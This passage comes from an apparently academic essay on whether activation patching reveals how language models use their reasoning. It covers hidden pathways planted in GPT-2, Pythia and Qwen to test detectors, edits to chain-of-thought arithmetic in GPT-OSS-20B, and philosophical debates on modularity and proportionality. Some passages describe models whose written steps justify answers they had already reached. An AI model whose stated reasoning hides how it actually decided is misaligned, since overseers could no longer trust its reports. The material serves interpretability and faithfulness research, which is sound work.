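*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a misleading direction doesn't need a dormant part either. Sutter and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and that also represents the subject's gender without using it for the verb. A patch along a mixture of the number and gender directions could make a difference in gender change the verb, as if the model wrote "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". The number direction normally affects the verb, and only its link with gender is artificial. They found such mixed directions in experiments on grammatical agreement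 and two-digit addition, using DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than the usual rotations. A check for normally silent components could miss these mixtures, because the directions they combine both vary on ordinary inputs.

### Planting pathways to know the right answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which successful patches worked by the normal route. Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the gender task, the model chooses between "he" and "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that". In the agreement task, it chooses between "is" and "are" after a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet".

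They patched the residual stream at the subject or the last token. The planted pathways started at an MLP a few layers later, from units that compute

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the input to that MLP at the last token, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value that u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt. Every unit is therefore inactive on all of these prompts, and Liu and Chen checked that the model's decisions on them stayed the same. A patch that pushes u·x above b activates the unit. They set the unit's strength so that exceeding b by one natural standard deviation would shift the logit difference by about 3.

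Each configuration with pathways had 24 planted units. Half used directions in which natural activations vary a lot, which a patch can reach by going too far in a familiar direction. The other half used directions in which natural activations barely vary, as in Makelov and colleagues' examples. The pathways came in four families:

| Family | What the planted units drive | What someone inspecting single neurons would see |
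|---|---|---|
| Silent | The output, directly | New units that are never active on benchmark prompts |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | A familiar neuron outside its usual range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Many neurons outside their usual ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its usual range | Normal values in an unusual combination |

To find which route a successful patch used, Liu and Chen repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If the patch no longer produced its answer, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways. The interventions included full patches, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS. They deliberately made some of these patches too strong, by up to four times for DAS and five times for mean differences,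 so the mix doesn't represent normal practice.

### Why distance fails

If hidden pathways come from unnatural states, it seems reasonable to look for patches that land far from natural activations. Liu and Chen tested this idea using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

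On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. The distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations scored about the same, and neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change.

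Reversing the score, so that closeness to natural states counts as suspicious, wouldn't solve the problem. The distances predicted agreement at near chance in the two Pythia models, and the reversed score would too. Distance does better when failed patches are included, with an AUROC of up to 0.84 for the nearest-neighbor version, but a researcher already knows which patches failed and needs to know which successes to trust.

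Grant and colleagues proposed a check that adds a patch's divergence to natural states and measures the effect. Among successful patches, its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. It did well in some settings but was not reliable across models and pathway families.

### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own detector examines what happens after the patch. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record each later MLP neuron's range at the last token, separately for each answer. Leave out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
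2. Apply the patch and record the logit difference, LD.
3. Apply the patch again, but force every later neuron into the range recorded for the answer that the patch produced. Record the new logit difference, LD_clamped.
4. Calculate how much of the answer's lead has disappeared, relative to a typical lead on natural prompts.

They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution, or HPC:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD| on natural prompts

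Suppose a patch makes the model answer "she" with a lead of 4 logits, and clamping neurons to their normal range reduces this to 1. If the typical natural lead is 3, HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Activity outside the normal range therefore adds 3 logits to the patched answer's lead, as much as the entire lead of an ordinary answer. If no later layer responds to a change, the change is harmless and its HPC is 0, however far it moves the patched activation from natural states.

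A variation first moves each layer's activation towards the 30 most similar natural activations, and then clamps the neurons. It can sometimes detect an unusual combination even if each neuron's value is normal. The AUROCs across the four models were:

| Pathways and task | Nearest-neighbor distance | Clamping | Clamping after moving towards similar activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, hijack and distributed, gender | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
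| Silent, hijack and distributed, agreement | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| In-range, gender | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| In-range, agreement | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

The high scores in the top two rows partly follow from the test's design. For the silent family, clamping switches off the planted units, which is almost the same procedure Liu and Chen used to decide which successes were wrong. They treat these results as a sanity check. The in-range family is the real test, and no detector was reliably better than chance there on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

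Small differences between these scores are not very reliable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and settings on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over several random seeds were much more stable.

### What trained searches do when a shortcut exists

Because DAS is rewarded only for the predicted output, a planted pathway is a valid solution if it is easier to use than the model's normal route. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways and counted the successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead:

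| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low figures for agreement to a strong natural signal, which made a shortcut less useful to the search. The search used in-range pathways less, with shares of 6–25% on gender, even though Liu and Chen made them ten times stronger to compensate for the limits on each neuron. All of these searches ran in the residual stream, so following Makelov and colleagues' advice about where to search wouldn't have prevented the problem.

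Liu and Chen also ran a search that excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. This search should fail if the genuine signal lies in those directions. On the gender task with visible pathways, it still succeeded in 8–26% of attempts, and the planted pathways dominated 76–100% of those successes. An experimenter who didn't know about the pathways could have mistaken these successes for evidence of a second representation of gender.

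These percentages don't estimate how often trained searches mislead researchers in practice. Liu and Chen built the pathways to be easy to trigger and strong enough to change the answer, and nobody knows how many comparable pathways a normal model contains.

They also changed the DAS objective on GPT-2, adding a penalty for pushing later MLP activations away from natural states that go with the intended answer. In the gender task with visible pathways, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes dominated by planted pathways fell from 98.5–100% to under 5%. DAS therefore still succeeded in most cases, but usually by a different route. This penalty differs from the loss that Grant and colleagues tested, which keeps the patched activation itself close to natural ones.

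In the restricted search, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of those that remained. Penalizing the wrong route can't lead a search to the genuine signal if the search has no access to that signal. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2, with the patch and the pathways each at a single layer.

### How common are hidden pathways in ordinary models?

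Liu and Chen then looked for the same signature in models without planted pathways. They counted successful patches with an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity contributed more than a typical natural lead. In every model and task, these made up at most 0.8% of successes with mean-difference patches, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions, and none of the successes with full patches.

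The restricted search's results varied by model. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded, the search succeeded in 24–33% of attempts on average, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task did show the signature, as did 47 of 155 when the search excluded four of the most variable directions instead of one. That is 30–32% of successes but only about 2% of attempts, because the search rarely succeeded. On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 successes showed it (12–14%). All of these cases occurred when Liu and Chen patched the last token at layer 20. The neurons involved are active on ordinary prompts, but the patch had driven them outside their usual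 range.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they had no planted pathway that they could switch off to confirm the route. Clamping can also exaggerate the dependence if later layers react to the clamping. Still, a share of 30% is a good reason to distrust a restricted search until someone has checked its successes by another method.

The low figures for standard patches need similar caution. In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. So a rate of zero is good evidence against visible pathways but almost no evidence against in-range ones. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions. Liu and Chen's results support the claim that standard patches on these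 two tasks and on the names task rarely depend on neurons outside their normal range, but they don't show that such patches rarely use hidden pathways.

### What carries over to patches on reasoning

Liu and Chen tested models on a choice between two possible next tokens, not on written reasoning. In the lookup experiment, Qwen3-4B writes the remaining steps after the patch and then answers. The patched name can affect those steps only through attention from later positions, which Liu and Chen's detector doesn't cover. Their prevalence figures therefore can't be applied to Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's flips.

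An experimenter could, however, adapt the method to test the worry that the model uses the step only when it conflicts with the prompt. For the Zorvan problem, this would require many ordinary runs in which the prompt and the steps both lead to "Ulmen". The experimenter would record each neuron's range at every position after the patched step, then clamp the patched run to those ranges while the model writes the rest. A neuron that responds only to conflicts between the prompt and the step would be inactive in the ordinary runs, so clamping would keep it inactive in the patched run too. If the answer still flipped, the model wouldn't need that neuron to follow the step. But the test could miss a conflict that affected attention or changed only the combination of neuron activations.

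The lookup patch also has an advantage over DAS, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane didn't train anything to produce the predicted answer. They copied the whole residual stream at the step's tokens, so no optimizer could have combined an ignored direction with a dormant one. Any direction dormant in the donor run stays dormant at the patched position. Combining the donor's step with the recipient's prompt can still activate a pathway downstream, but the patch wasn't selected for that effect.

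Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this advantage to measure how much a trained search exaggerates. They prove that if someone splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole:

effect of whole ≈ effect of chosen part + effect of the rest

The approximation ignores second- and higher-order terms in the change, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, patching the learned direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, while patching the full activation reduced it by 123.6%. By this formula, the rest would have increased the lead by about 17 percentage points. The learned direction's higher score doesn't mean that it isolates the position signal better than the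 full activation does.

Much larger excesses occur with the usual training objective, which rewards making the predicted answer more probable without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that DAS learned just before the output shifted the log odds of the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead of maximizing its own effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned effect close to that target, so most of the excess had come from the direction's training objective and not from the model.

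Comparing a learned direction with a full patch at the same place is a useful check when using DAS on reasoning steps. It would have exposed the problem with the direction in GPT-2's MLP, where patching the direction reduced the lead by 46.7% although patching the whole activation increased it. But the check can't establish whether the effect comes through a route the model normally uses. In the toy network, patching the mixed direction and patching the whole activation both change the output by 4, so the misleading direction passes the check.

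A full patch can still copy an answer stored next to the step. Varying the donor protects against this and doesn't require a trained search, which might find a shortcut. An experimenter who does train a search should test it on new names and prompts, then repeat it in a part of the network where it should fail, such as an MLP with random weights. If the search succeeds there, it can produce the predicted answer without finding anything the model learned.

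## Modularity: whether the rest of the model works the same way after the patch

A patch that changes only the content of a step can still mislead if it makes the model rely on that step more or less than it normally would. The third premise of the argument rules this out by assuming that intervening on one variable leaves the other causal relations in the system unchanged, a condition philosophers call modularity.

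### Salt water, toasters and carburetors

Woodward, in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, uses the example of a salt solution that flows through four connected chambers. The salt concentrations X₁ to X₄ follow three equations:

X₂ = aX₁

X₃ = bX₁

X₄ = cX₂ + dX₃

To find out how chamber 2 affects chamber 4, an experimenter installs a new pipe that adds salt to chamber 2. If X₂ rises by one unit, X₄ should rise by c. But suppose installing the new pipe breaks the pipe between chambers 1 and 3, so chamber 3 gets no salt. If all four coefficients are 0.5 and X₁ is 10, X₂ rises from 5 to 6 and X₃ falls from 5 to 0, so X₄ falls from 5 to 3. The experimenter would conclude that salt in chamber 2 lowers the concentration in chamber 4, although each unit raises it by 0.5.

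In a modular system, an intervention on X₂ replaces only the equation for X₂, and the other two still hold. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward make modularity central to their account of causation. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they use it to argue for the causal Markov condition, a standard rule for inferring causes from statistics. They consider this rule implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate effects.

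In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) objects that many real systems aren't modular. In a toaster, a lever pushes the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move it separately while the toaster is intact, yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or nothing inside it would cause anything else.

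Cartwright's most relevant example in *Causation* is the carburetor, which mixes air and gasoline for an engine. She explains that several of the laws that describe it depend on the shape of the same chamber. Widening a narrow passage to let more gasoline through would also change the drop in air pressure that sucks the gasoline in, so an engineer can't alter one of these laws and leave the rest alone.

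Hausman replies that the full cause of any event is very complex. Two effects rarely share every part of their causes, so something could usually change one without changing the other. The bolts, for instance, matter to the rack but not to the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the toaster a toaster of that design, not a cause at work inside it. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accept that her criticism exposed gaps in their argument and reconstruct it, but they aren't persuaded by some of her other objections. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, remains unconvinced. She says their proof assumes that any relation passing a certain test is causal, which differs from assuming that causes are useful for manipulating effects.

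In *The Manipulated Mechanism*, Goodman-Wilson (2011) defends modularity for biology and discusses an experiment that shows how to study tightly connected parts. When a nerve cell fires, voltage and current affect each other in feedback loops. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage fixed, which broke the loops and let them measure the current.

Researchers who use patching don't need to settle this dispute. Cartwright accepts that it makes sense to ask what an intervention would do in a modular system. She denies only that all systems are modular, so experimenters have to check whether the model they are patching is.

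### Fixed weights and changing rules

If a neural network is described in enough detail, modularity holds by construction. A patch overwrites an activation without changing the model's weights, so every later layer applies the same function as before to whatever input it receives.

"The answer follows from the stated step" is a much coarser description. It summarizes a huge number of operations, and it can be true in some internal states and false in others even though no weight has changed. Attention shows how. When a later position gathers information from earlier ones, an attention head computes a weighted sum:

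information gathered = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is a vector computed at an earlier position, and each w is the share of attention that position gets. The model calculates these shares from its activations, so a step's influence isn't fixed, as it would be if the shares were constants. Changing a step can change how much attention the step receives. When that happens, one change alters two relations at once, as changing the shape of the carburetor's chamber does.

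By Woodward's conditions, a patch can be a good intervention even if it reduces the model's attention to the patched step. Judea Pearl's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, requires every other mechanism to stay intact, apparently including the one that connects the target to its effects. Woodward avoids that requirement because it would be circular to use it in defining what it means for the target to have effects. A patch that reduces attention to the step shows what happens when the step changes and the model reacts, but not how much the model was using the step beforehand.

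### A step that the model reads but that shows no effect

Suppose a model has two sources for a number it needs. S is the number in the stated step, and D is the number it computes directly from the question. The model uses S if the two agree and D if they don't. On an ordinary run, both are 7.

| What the experimenter does | S | D | Source the model reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | S | 7 |
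| Patches S | 8 | 7 | D | 7 |
| Patches D | 7 | 8 | D | 8 |
| Patches both | 8 | 8 | S | 8 |
| Patches S and keeps the model reading S | 8 | 7 | S | 8 |
| Patches D and keeps the model reading S | 7 | 8 | S | 7 |

Patching S and D separately suggests the opposite of what happens in the ordinary run. S seems to have no effect and D seems to determine the answer, although the model reads S. Trying more numbers wouldn't help, because the answer equals D for every combination of S and D. The experimenter can discover the role of S only by holding the reading rule fixed.

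Whether the answer depends on S here is partly a question of what "depends" means. Changing S alone would not have changed the answer, so the null result is correct in that sense. But the answer also gets its value from S. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a theory that captures this second sense by allowing partial interventions, which leave chosen variables undisturbed. In the example, S counts as a cause because changing it would change the answer if the model kept reading S.

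The second sense is the relevant one for finding out which number the model used on this run, and the first for finding out whether a mistake in the written step would have made the answer wrong. Here it wouldn't have, because D would have kept the answer correct.

The opposite rule produces a misleading flip. If the model reads D when the sources agree and S when they don't, the answer always equals S. Patching S to a different value then always changes the answer, even though the model reads D on ordinary runs. This is the worry about conflict between the prompt and the step in the lookup experiment. Holding the reading rule fixed would again expose the error.

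### Editing sums in GPT-OSS-20B

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model released by OpenAI in 2025. They chose the addition of two three-digit numbers because the model may be able to do it without writing steps, which leaves open whether it uses the steps when they are present. The model's own reasoning varied in format, so they generated 256 standardized chains of thought that differ only in their numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then adds each part in turn ("111 + 400 = 511", "511 + 30 = 541", "541 + 5 = 546"). It then gives the total in a sentence that begins "So the sum is".

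In the first experiment, they edited one number in the text and checked the next result the model wrote. If "511 + 30 =" becomes "611 + 30 =", a model that uses the written number should continue with 641, and one that ignores it should continue with 541. Across five kinds of step, the result reflected the edit in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model only had to copy the total after "So the sum is", it wrote the original total about half the time.

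Kang and colleagues infer that in at least those cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. The experiment doesn't establish this, because in the example with S and D, editing S leaves the original answer unchanged even though the model normally reads S. Kang and colleagues raise a similar possibility and test it later.

In the second experiment, the model continued freely after the edit. Two annotators labeled 60 continuations from five addition problems with 12 edits each. Kang and colleagues then adjusted the instructions for the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 until it agreed with the annotators on 57 of the 60, and had it label all 3,072 continuations.

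| What the model did after the edit | Annotators | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an odd step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Carried the error through the steps, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one odd step, "252 + 175 = 252 + 500 - 325", an inserted 500 doesn't change the total because the model then subtracts 325. Kang and colleagues treat the last two kinds of continuation as justification of an answer that the model had already reached. The corrections are ambiguous because the model might have been responding either to an incorrect sum or to a step that didn't lead to a total it had already computed.

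Researchers commonly test faithfulness by inserting an error into the reasoning and judging the reasoning unfaithful if the model still reaches its original answer. By that standard, 58 of the 60 continuations would count as unfaithful, including 44 in which the model openly corrected the mistake. Kang and colleagues reject the test for this reason, and because an inserted error can lead the model to reason in a way it otherwise wouldn't.

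### Patching by layer and freezing attention

The third experiment focused on the second sum, "511 + 30 = 541". Kang and colleagues patched the number's activation at one layer at a time instead of editing the text. The model mostly produced the new result when they patched at layers 5 to 19, and mostly produced the original result when they patched earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistent number, so they miss a patch made after them.

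Late patches probably fail because information about the number has already reached other positions. To find out where the improvement at layer 5 comes from, Kang and colleagues patched every layer up to a given one and saw a similar pattern. This suggests that the model marks the inconsistency at the number's own position, and that a later patch overwrites the mark.

However, the patched activation comes from a run on a different addition problem, so it could also contain a stored answer. Copying 641 along with 611 would raise the success rate without any detection. The check with several layers doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both concern what the activation contains.

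The fourth experiment avoids this problem by editing the text again instead of copying activations from the altered number's donor. Kang and colleagues recorded the attention patterns, meaning how every position divides its attention among positions, from 20 other addition problems and forced the model to use them on the 256 edited problems. The positions line up because the chains have the same format.

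| Attention during the edited run | Result follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to react to the edit | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from other problems with an edit | 14.7% |
| Frozen to patterns from other problems without an edit ("clean") | 73.3% |

With clean attention, the model used the edited number far more often. The middle condition is an important control because freezing attention might have changed the result whichever patterns the experimenters used. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model responds to an edit by shifting attention away from the edited number, and that an experiment meant to measure a step's influence can reduce it.

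They also tried to remove the suspected mark directly. Subtracting a vector associated with doubt and backtracking at layer 12 raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%. Adding it lowered the rate, and random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited activations was small, and its direction was almost unrelated to the doubt vector's. Subtracting an enlarged version of that difference raised the rate to only 30.9%. Kang and colleagues call these results inconclusive about how the model marks an edit. Subtracting the doubt vector might simply make the model less likely to question any number.

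### Which condition describes ordinary runs?

The free condition doesn't describe ordinary runs well, because the edit creates a conflict that ordinary runs lack. But applying clean attention to an inconsistent transcript is also unnatural, because a model normally computes its attention from the text it is processing, whereas here the attention comes from a different problem in which all the numbers agree.

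Kang and colleagues found signs of damage from this mismatch. At the step that copies the total, the model followed the edit less often with either kind of frozen attention than with free attention. At the first sum, freezing attention to the pattern from edited runs often led to stray numbers. Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing disrupts several computations at once, and that the model tends to keep the original answer because more of those computations support it.

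The comparison between the two frozen conditions is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone. Cartwright points out that doctors usually deal with a drug's psychological effect by giving a control group something outwardly similar and comparing the groups, rather than by looking for a way to give the drug without that effect. The same reasoning applies here. Both frozen conditions use attention taken from other problems, so the disruption this causes should be roughly similar in each. The gap of 58.6 percentage points between them is good evidence that the kind of attention matters.

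It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the written number in 73.3% of ordinary runs. Disruption could make this figure too low. The figure could also be too high, because different problems seem to use different attention heads, and borrowed attention might block a route the model would normally use for that problem. Freezing attention on unedited problems would provide a baseline, since any wrong answers there would come from the borrowing alone.

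Another result in the paper makes the case stronger. The number 511 appears twice, once as the result of "111 + 400" and once at the start of "511 + 30". Kang and colleagues edited the copies separately and together:

| Edited text | Next sum follows the edit |
|---|---|
| First copy of 511 | 9.4% |
| Second copy of 511 | 21.1% |
| Both copies | 100.0% |

When the copies agree, as they do on ordinary runs, the model follows them, even if both are wrong and the question and the earlier "111 + 400" still imply 511. The final answer behaves similarly. The model writes the total twice before answering. Editing only the second copy never changed the answer, while editing both changed it in 99.2% of cases.

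These results look more like the model checking for agreement within the text than like it knowing the right answer and protecting it from every edit. The two copies alone would give no reason to prefer the first in one case and the second in the other, so when they disagree, something else must favor the original number. Kang and colleagues think this third source is usually the original question. The low average of 39.3% may be partly due to editing one copy at a time.

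Editing both copies can't show which source the model uses when all of them agree. The model could take the number from the question on ordinary runs and use the text only when both copies contradict the question. The experiment with clean attention addresses this possibility because it keeps the flow of information close to normal. Together, the two results make it likely that the second sum normally depends on the written number, even though editing a single copy suggests otherwise in almost four out of five cases.

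This conclusion applies to one step of an easy task, in chains that the experimenters wrote in the model's style. Clean attention had a similar but usually smaller effect on a few other steps. With other prompts and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most steps followed the edit either almost always or almost never. The effect of single edits also varies across studies. In the lookup experiment, editing the text changed more answers than patching did.

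### Redundant causes and self-repair

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why redundancy is a general problem for experiments of this kind. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks each time.

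In a second version, called pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first and alone breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Removing Suzy's rock still makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. The model with S and D is closer to this case, because D supplies the answer only if S is missing. The two copies of 511 look more like overdetermination.

Researchers encountered pre-emption in language models when they began ablating attention heads. In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that normally supplied a name and found that "backup heads" took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar recovery after ablating larger components and called it the Hydra effect. Kang and colleagues point out that in such self-repair, the backups do the same job as the original components, so the model's behavior stays the same. A small error is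 enough to trigger the switch they found, without an ablation, and the switch changes whether the written steps describe what the model is doing.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers hadn't yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Several causes usually add up, so removing one has at least a small effect. The edits to 511 don't settle this, because additive effects can produce the same pattern. Suppose the original result leads by 5 logits and editing either copy reduces the lead by 3. After one edit the original still leads by 2, but after both the new result leads by 1. Editing one copy therefore has a measurable effect, but it doesn't show up in a count of changed answers. Kang and colleagues found that the original and new results often both had substantial probability after an edit. The two computations seem to run side by side, with the edit changing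 the balance between them.

An ablation can also remove the effect of an intervention while leaving ordinary behavior intact. In one of their tasks, Shih and colleagues edited a hidden state and measured how selectively the model updated the next one. Disabling a single attention connection at layer 22 reduced the selectivity score from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring it brought the score back. But with the connection disabled, the model behaved normally on unedited runs. Either ordinary runs use the connection but have another route to the same result, or they don't use it at all. The ablation shows how the edit takes effect, but not which of these explanations is right.

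Even without redundancy, an early step can seem irrelevant because dependence doesn't always carry over from one link in a chain to the next. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Many of the continuations in the addition experiment have this form. The inserted error causes the model to write a correction, and the correction leads to the right answer, but the answer would also have been right without the error.

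Showing that each step depends on the previous one doesn't show that the answer depends on the first step. Mueller cites two conditions that together would guarantee this dependence: every causal path from the first step to the answer goes through the middle step, and the first step can bring about every value the middle step can take. A model that can still use the question doesn't meet the first condition.

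### When a null result counts against dependence

If a patch doesn't change the answer, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the step. An experimenter has to rule out several others first:

| Why the answer might stay the same | Check |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't register the change | Confirm that the same change works where the model must copy the number |
| Another copy of the step remains | Change all the copies together |
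| The model stops reading the step when it detects a conflict | Freeze attention to patterns from unedited runs, with patterns from edited runs as a control |
| Another route supplies the same answer | Change both routes together, then restore one at a time |
| Later positions have already read the step | Patch at several layers |
| The effect is too small to change the answer | Measure the logit difference |
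| The model corrects the error in writing | Read the continuation |

A null result that passes these checks is strong evidence against dependence. Without the checks, it shows only that this change, made in this way, didn't alter the answer. That can still support a narrower claim. For example, the 21.1% rate is a fair measure of how often an uncorrected error in one copy of a number would affect the next sum, provided that the model reacts to its own errors as it does to inserted ones.

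The frozen-attention test needs changes before it can work on lookups. In addition problems, the numbers the model needs are always at the same positions. In the Zorvan problem, the model has to use the name in the step to find the right fact in the prompt, and it does this search with attention. Attention frozen from an ordinary run with Melk would point to Melk's friend, so the answer might remain "Tibra" even if the model relied on the step. Attention frozen from a run with Dasko would point to Dasko's friend, and could produce "Ulmen" even if the model ignored the step. An experimenter would have to freeze only the attention from later positions to the step, and let the search through the facts respond to the new name.

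## Proportionality: whether the patched variable is the reasoning that the text states

Even if a patch has no side effects, works through computation the model normally uses, and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone, the researcher still has to say what it changed. The patch replaced thousands of numbers, and "the step now names Dasko" is only one description of that change. The fourth premise assumes this description is the right one. Philosophers use the term "proportionality" when they discuss how to choose between descriptions of a cause.

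### A pigeon that pecks at red

The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Someone trains a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Both the scarlet color and the red color seem to have caused the pecking, but "red" is the better answer because the pigeon would have pecked at maroon too.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, quotes Yablo's exact condition, which has two parts. A property is proportional to an effect if:

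1. The effect would not have occurred if only a more general version of the property had been present.
2. The effect would still have occurred without any particular more specific version of it.

"Scarlet" fails the first part, because the pigeon would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. "Red" passes both, because the pigeon would have ignored a target of another color and pecked at a red one that wasn't scarlet.

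Woodward restates the idea in terms of variables. A causal claim can be faulty because it describes a dependence that doesn't exist or because it leaves out one that does. The variable "scarlet or not scarlet" captures a real dependence, since changing the target from scarlet to blue does stop the pecking. But it leaves out that the pigeon also pecks at other reds. A variable is better the less it leads to either fault, so proportionality is a matter of degree.

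### Objections and a reply

In *Against proportionality* (2012), Shapiro and Sober take proportionality to mean that a cause is described in no more detail than is necessary to bring about its effect. Woodward discusses their counterexample, in which Y depends on X and is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. X didn't have to be 3 for Y to be 6, yet it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6. Shapiro and Sober also rely on the idea that causal claims are contrastive, meaning they compare the cause with some alternative. For example, showing a pigeon scarlet instead of blue made it peck, but showing it scarlet instead of maroon made no difference.

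Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality either can't favor general descriptions or favors absurdly general ones. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red targets, and the variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the variable satisfies Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality, although it is no better than "scarlet or not". Requiring the values to cover every possibility makes the best cause too general. If food, a tickle on the chin and electrical stimulation of the cerebellum also make the pigeon peck, the best cause becomes "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", which hardly explains anything.

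In his 2018 version, Woodward answers these cases by comparing true claims and preferring those that show more of what the effect depends on. A function that gives 6 for both 3 and 22 shows all of this dependence, so it has no fault. The variable with the values scarlet and cyan omits what happens with maroon and green. The lumped cause hides the fact that an experimenter can change the color and the tickling separately. For example, a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling.

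Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, object on different grounds. They measure proportionality with information theory, where H is the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and I is how much an intervention on the cause reduces the uncertainty about the effect:

proportionality = I(cause; effect) / H(cause, effect)

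specificity = I(cause; effect) / H(effect)

Suppose the pigeon sees scarlet, maroon, blue and green equally often:

| Description of the cause | Proportionality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Red or not red | 1 | 1 |
| The exact shade | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.21 | 0.31 |

"Red or not red" is more proportional to the pigeon's pecking than the exact shade is, but it doesn't help us predict the pecking any better, because a coarse description can never contain more information about an effect than the detailed one it summarizes. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are independent of lower-level ones, and that specificity is more informative.

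This is a good objection to the view that general causes are always better than detailed ones, but Woodward claims only that a general description can be equally good. It is equally good when the remaining detail is conditionally irrelevant. Once the target is red, for example, its exact shade makes no difference to the pecking. For a patch, "the step names Dasko" therefore doesn't have to be a better description than the full list of numbers, but the researcher does have to show that once the name is fixed, the other differences between activations don't change the answer.

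### Three descriptions of one patch

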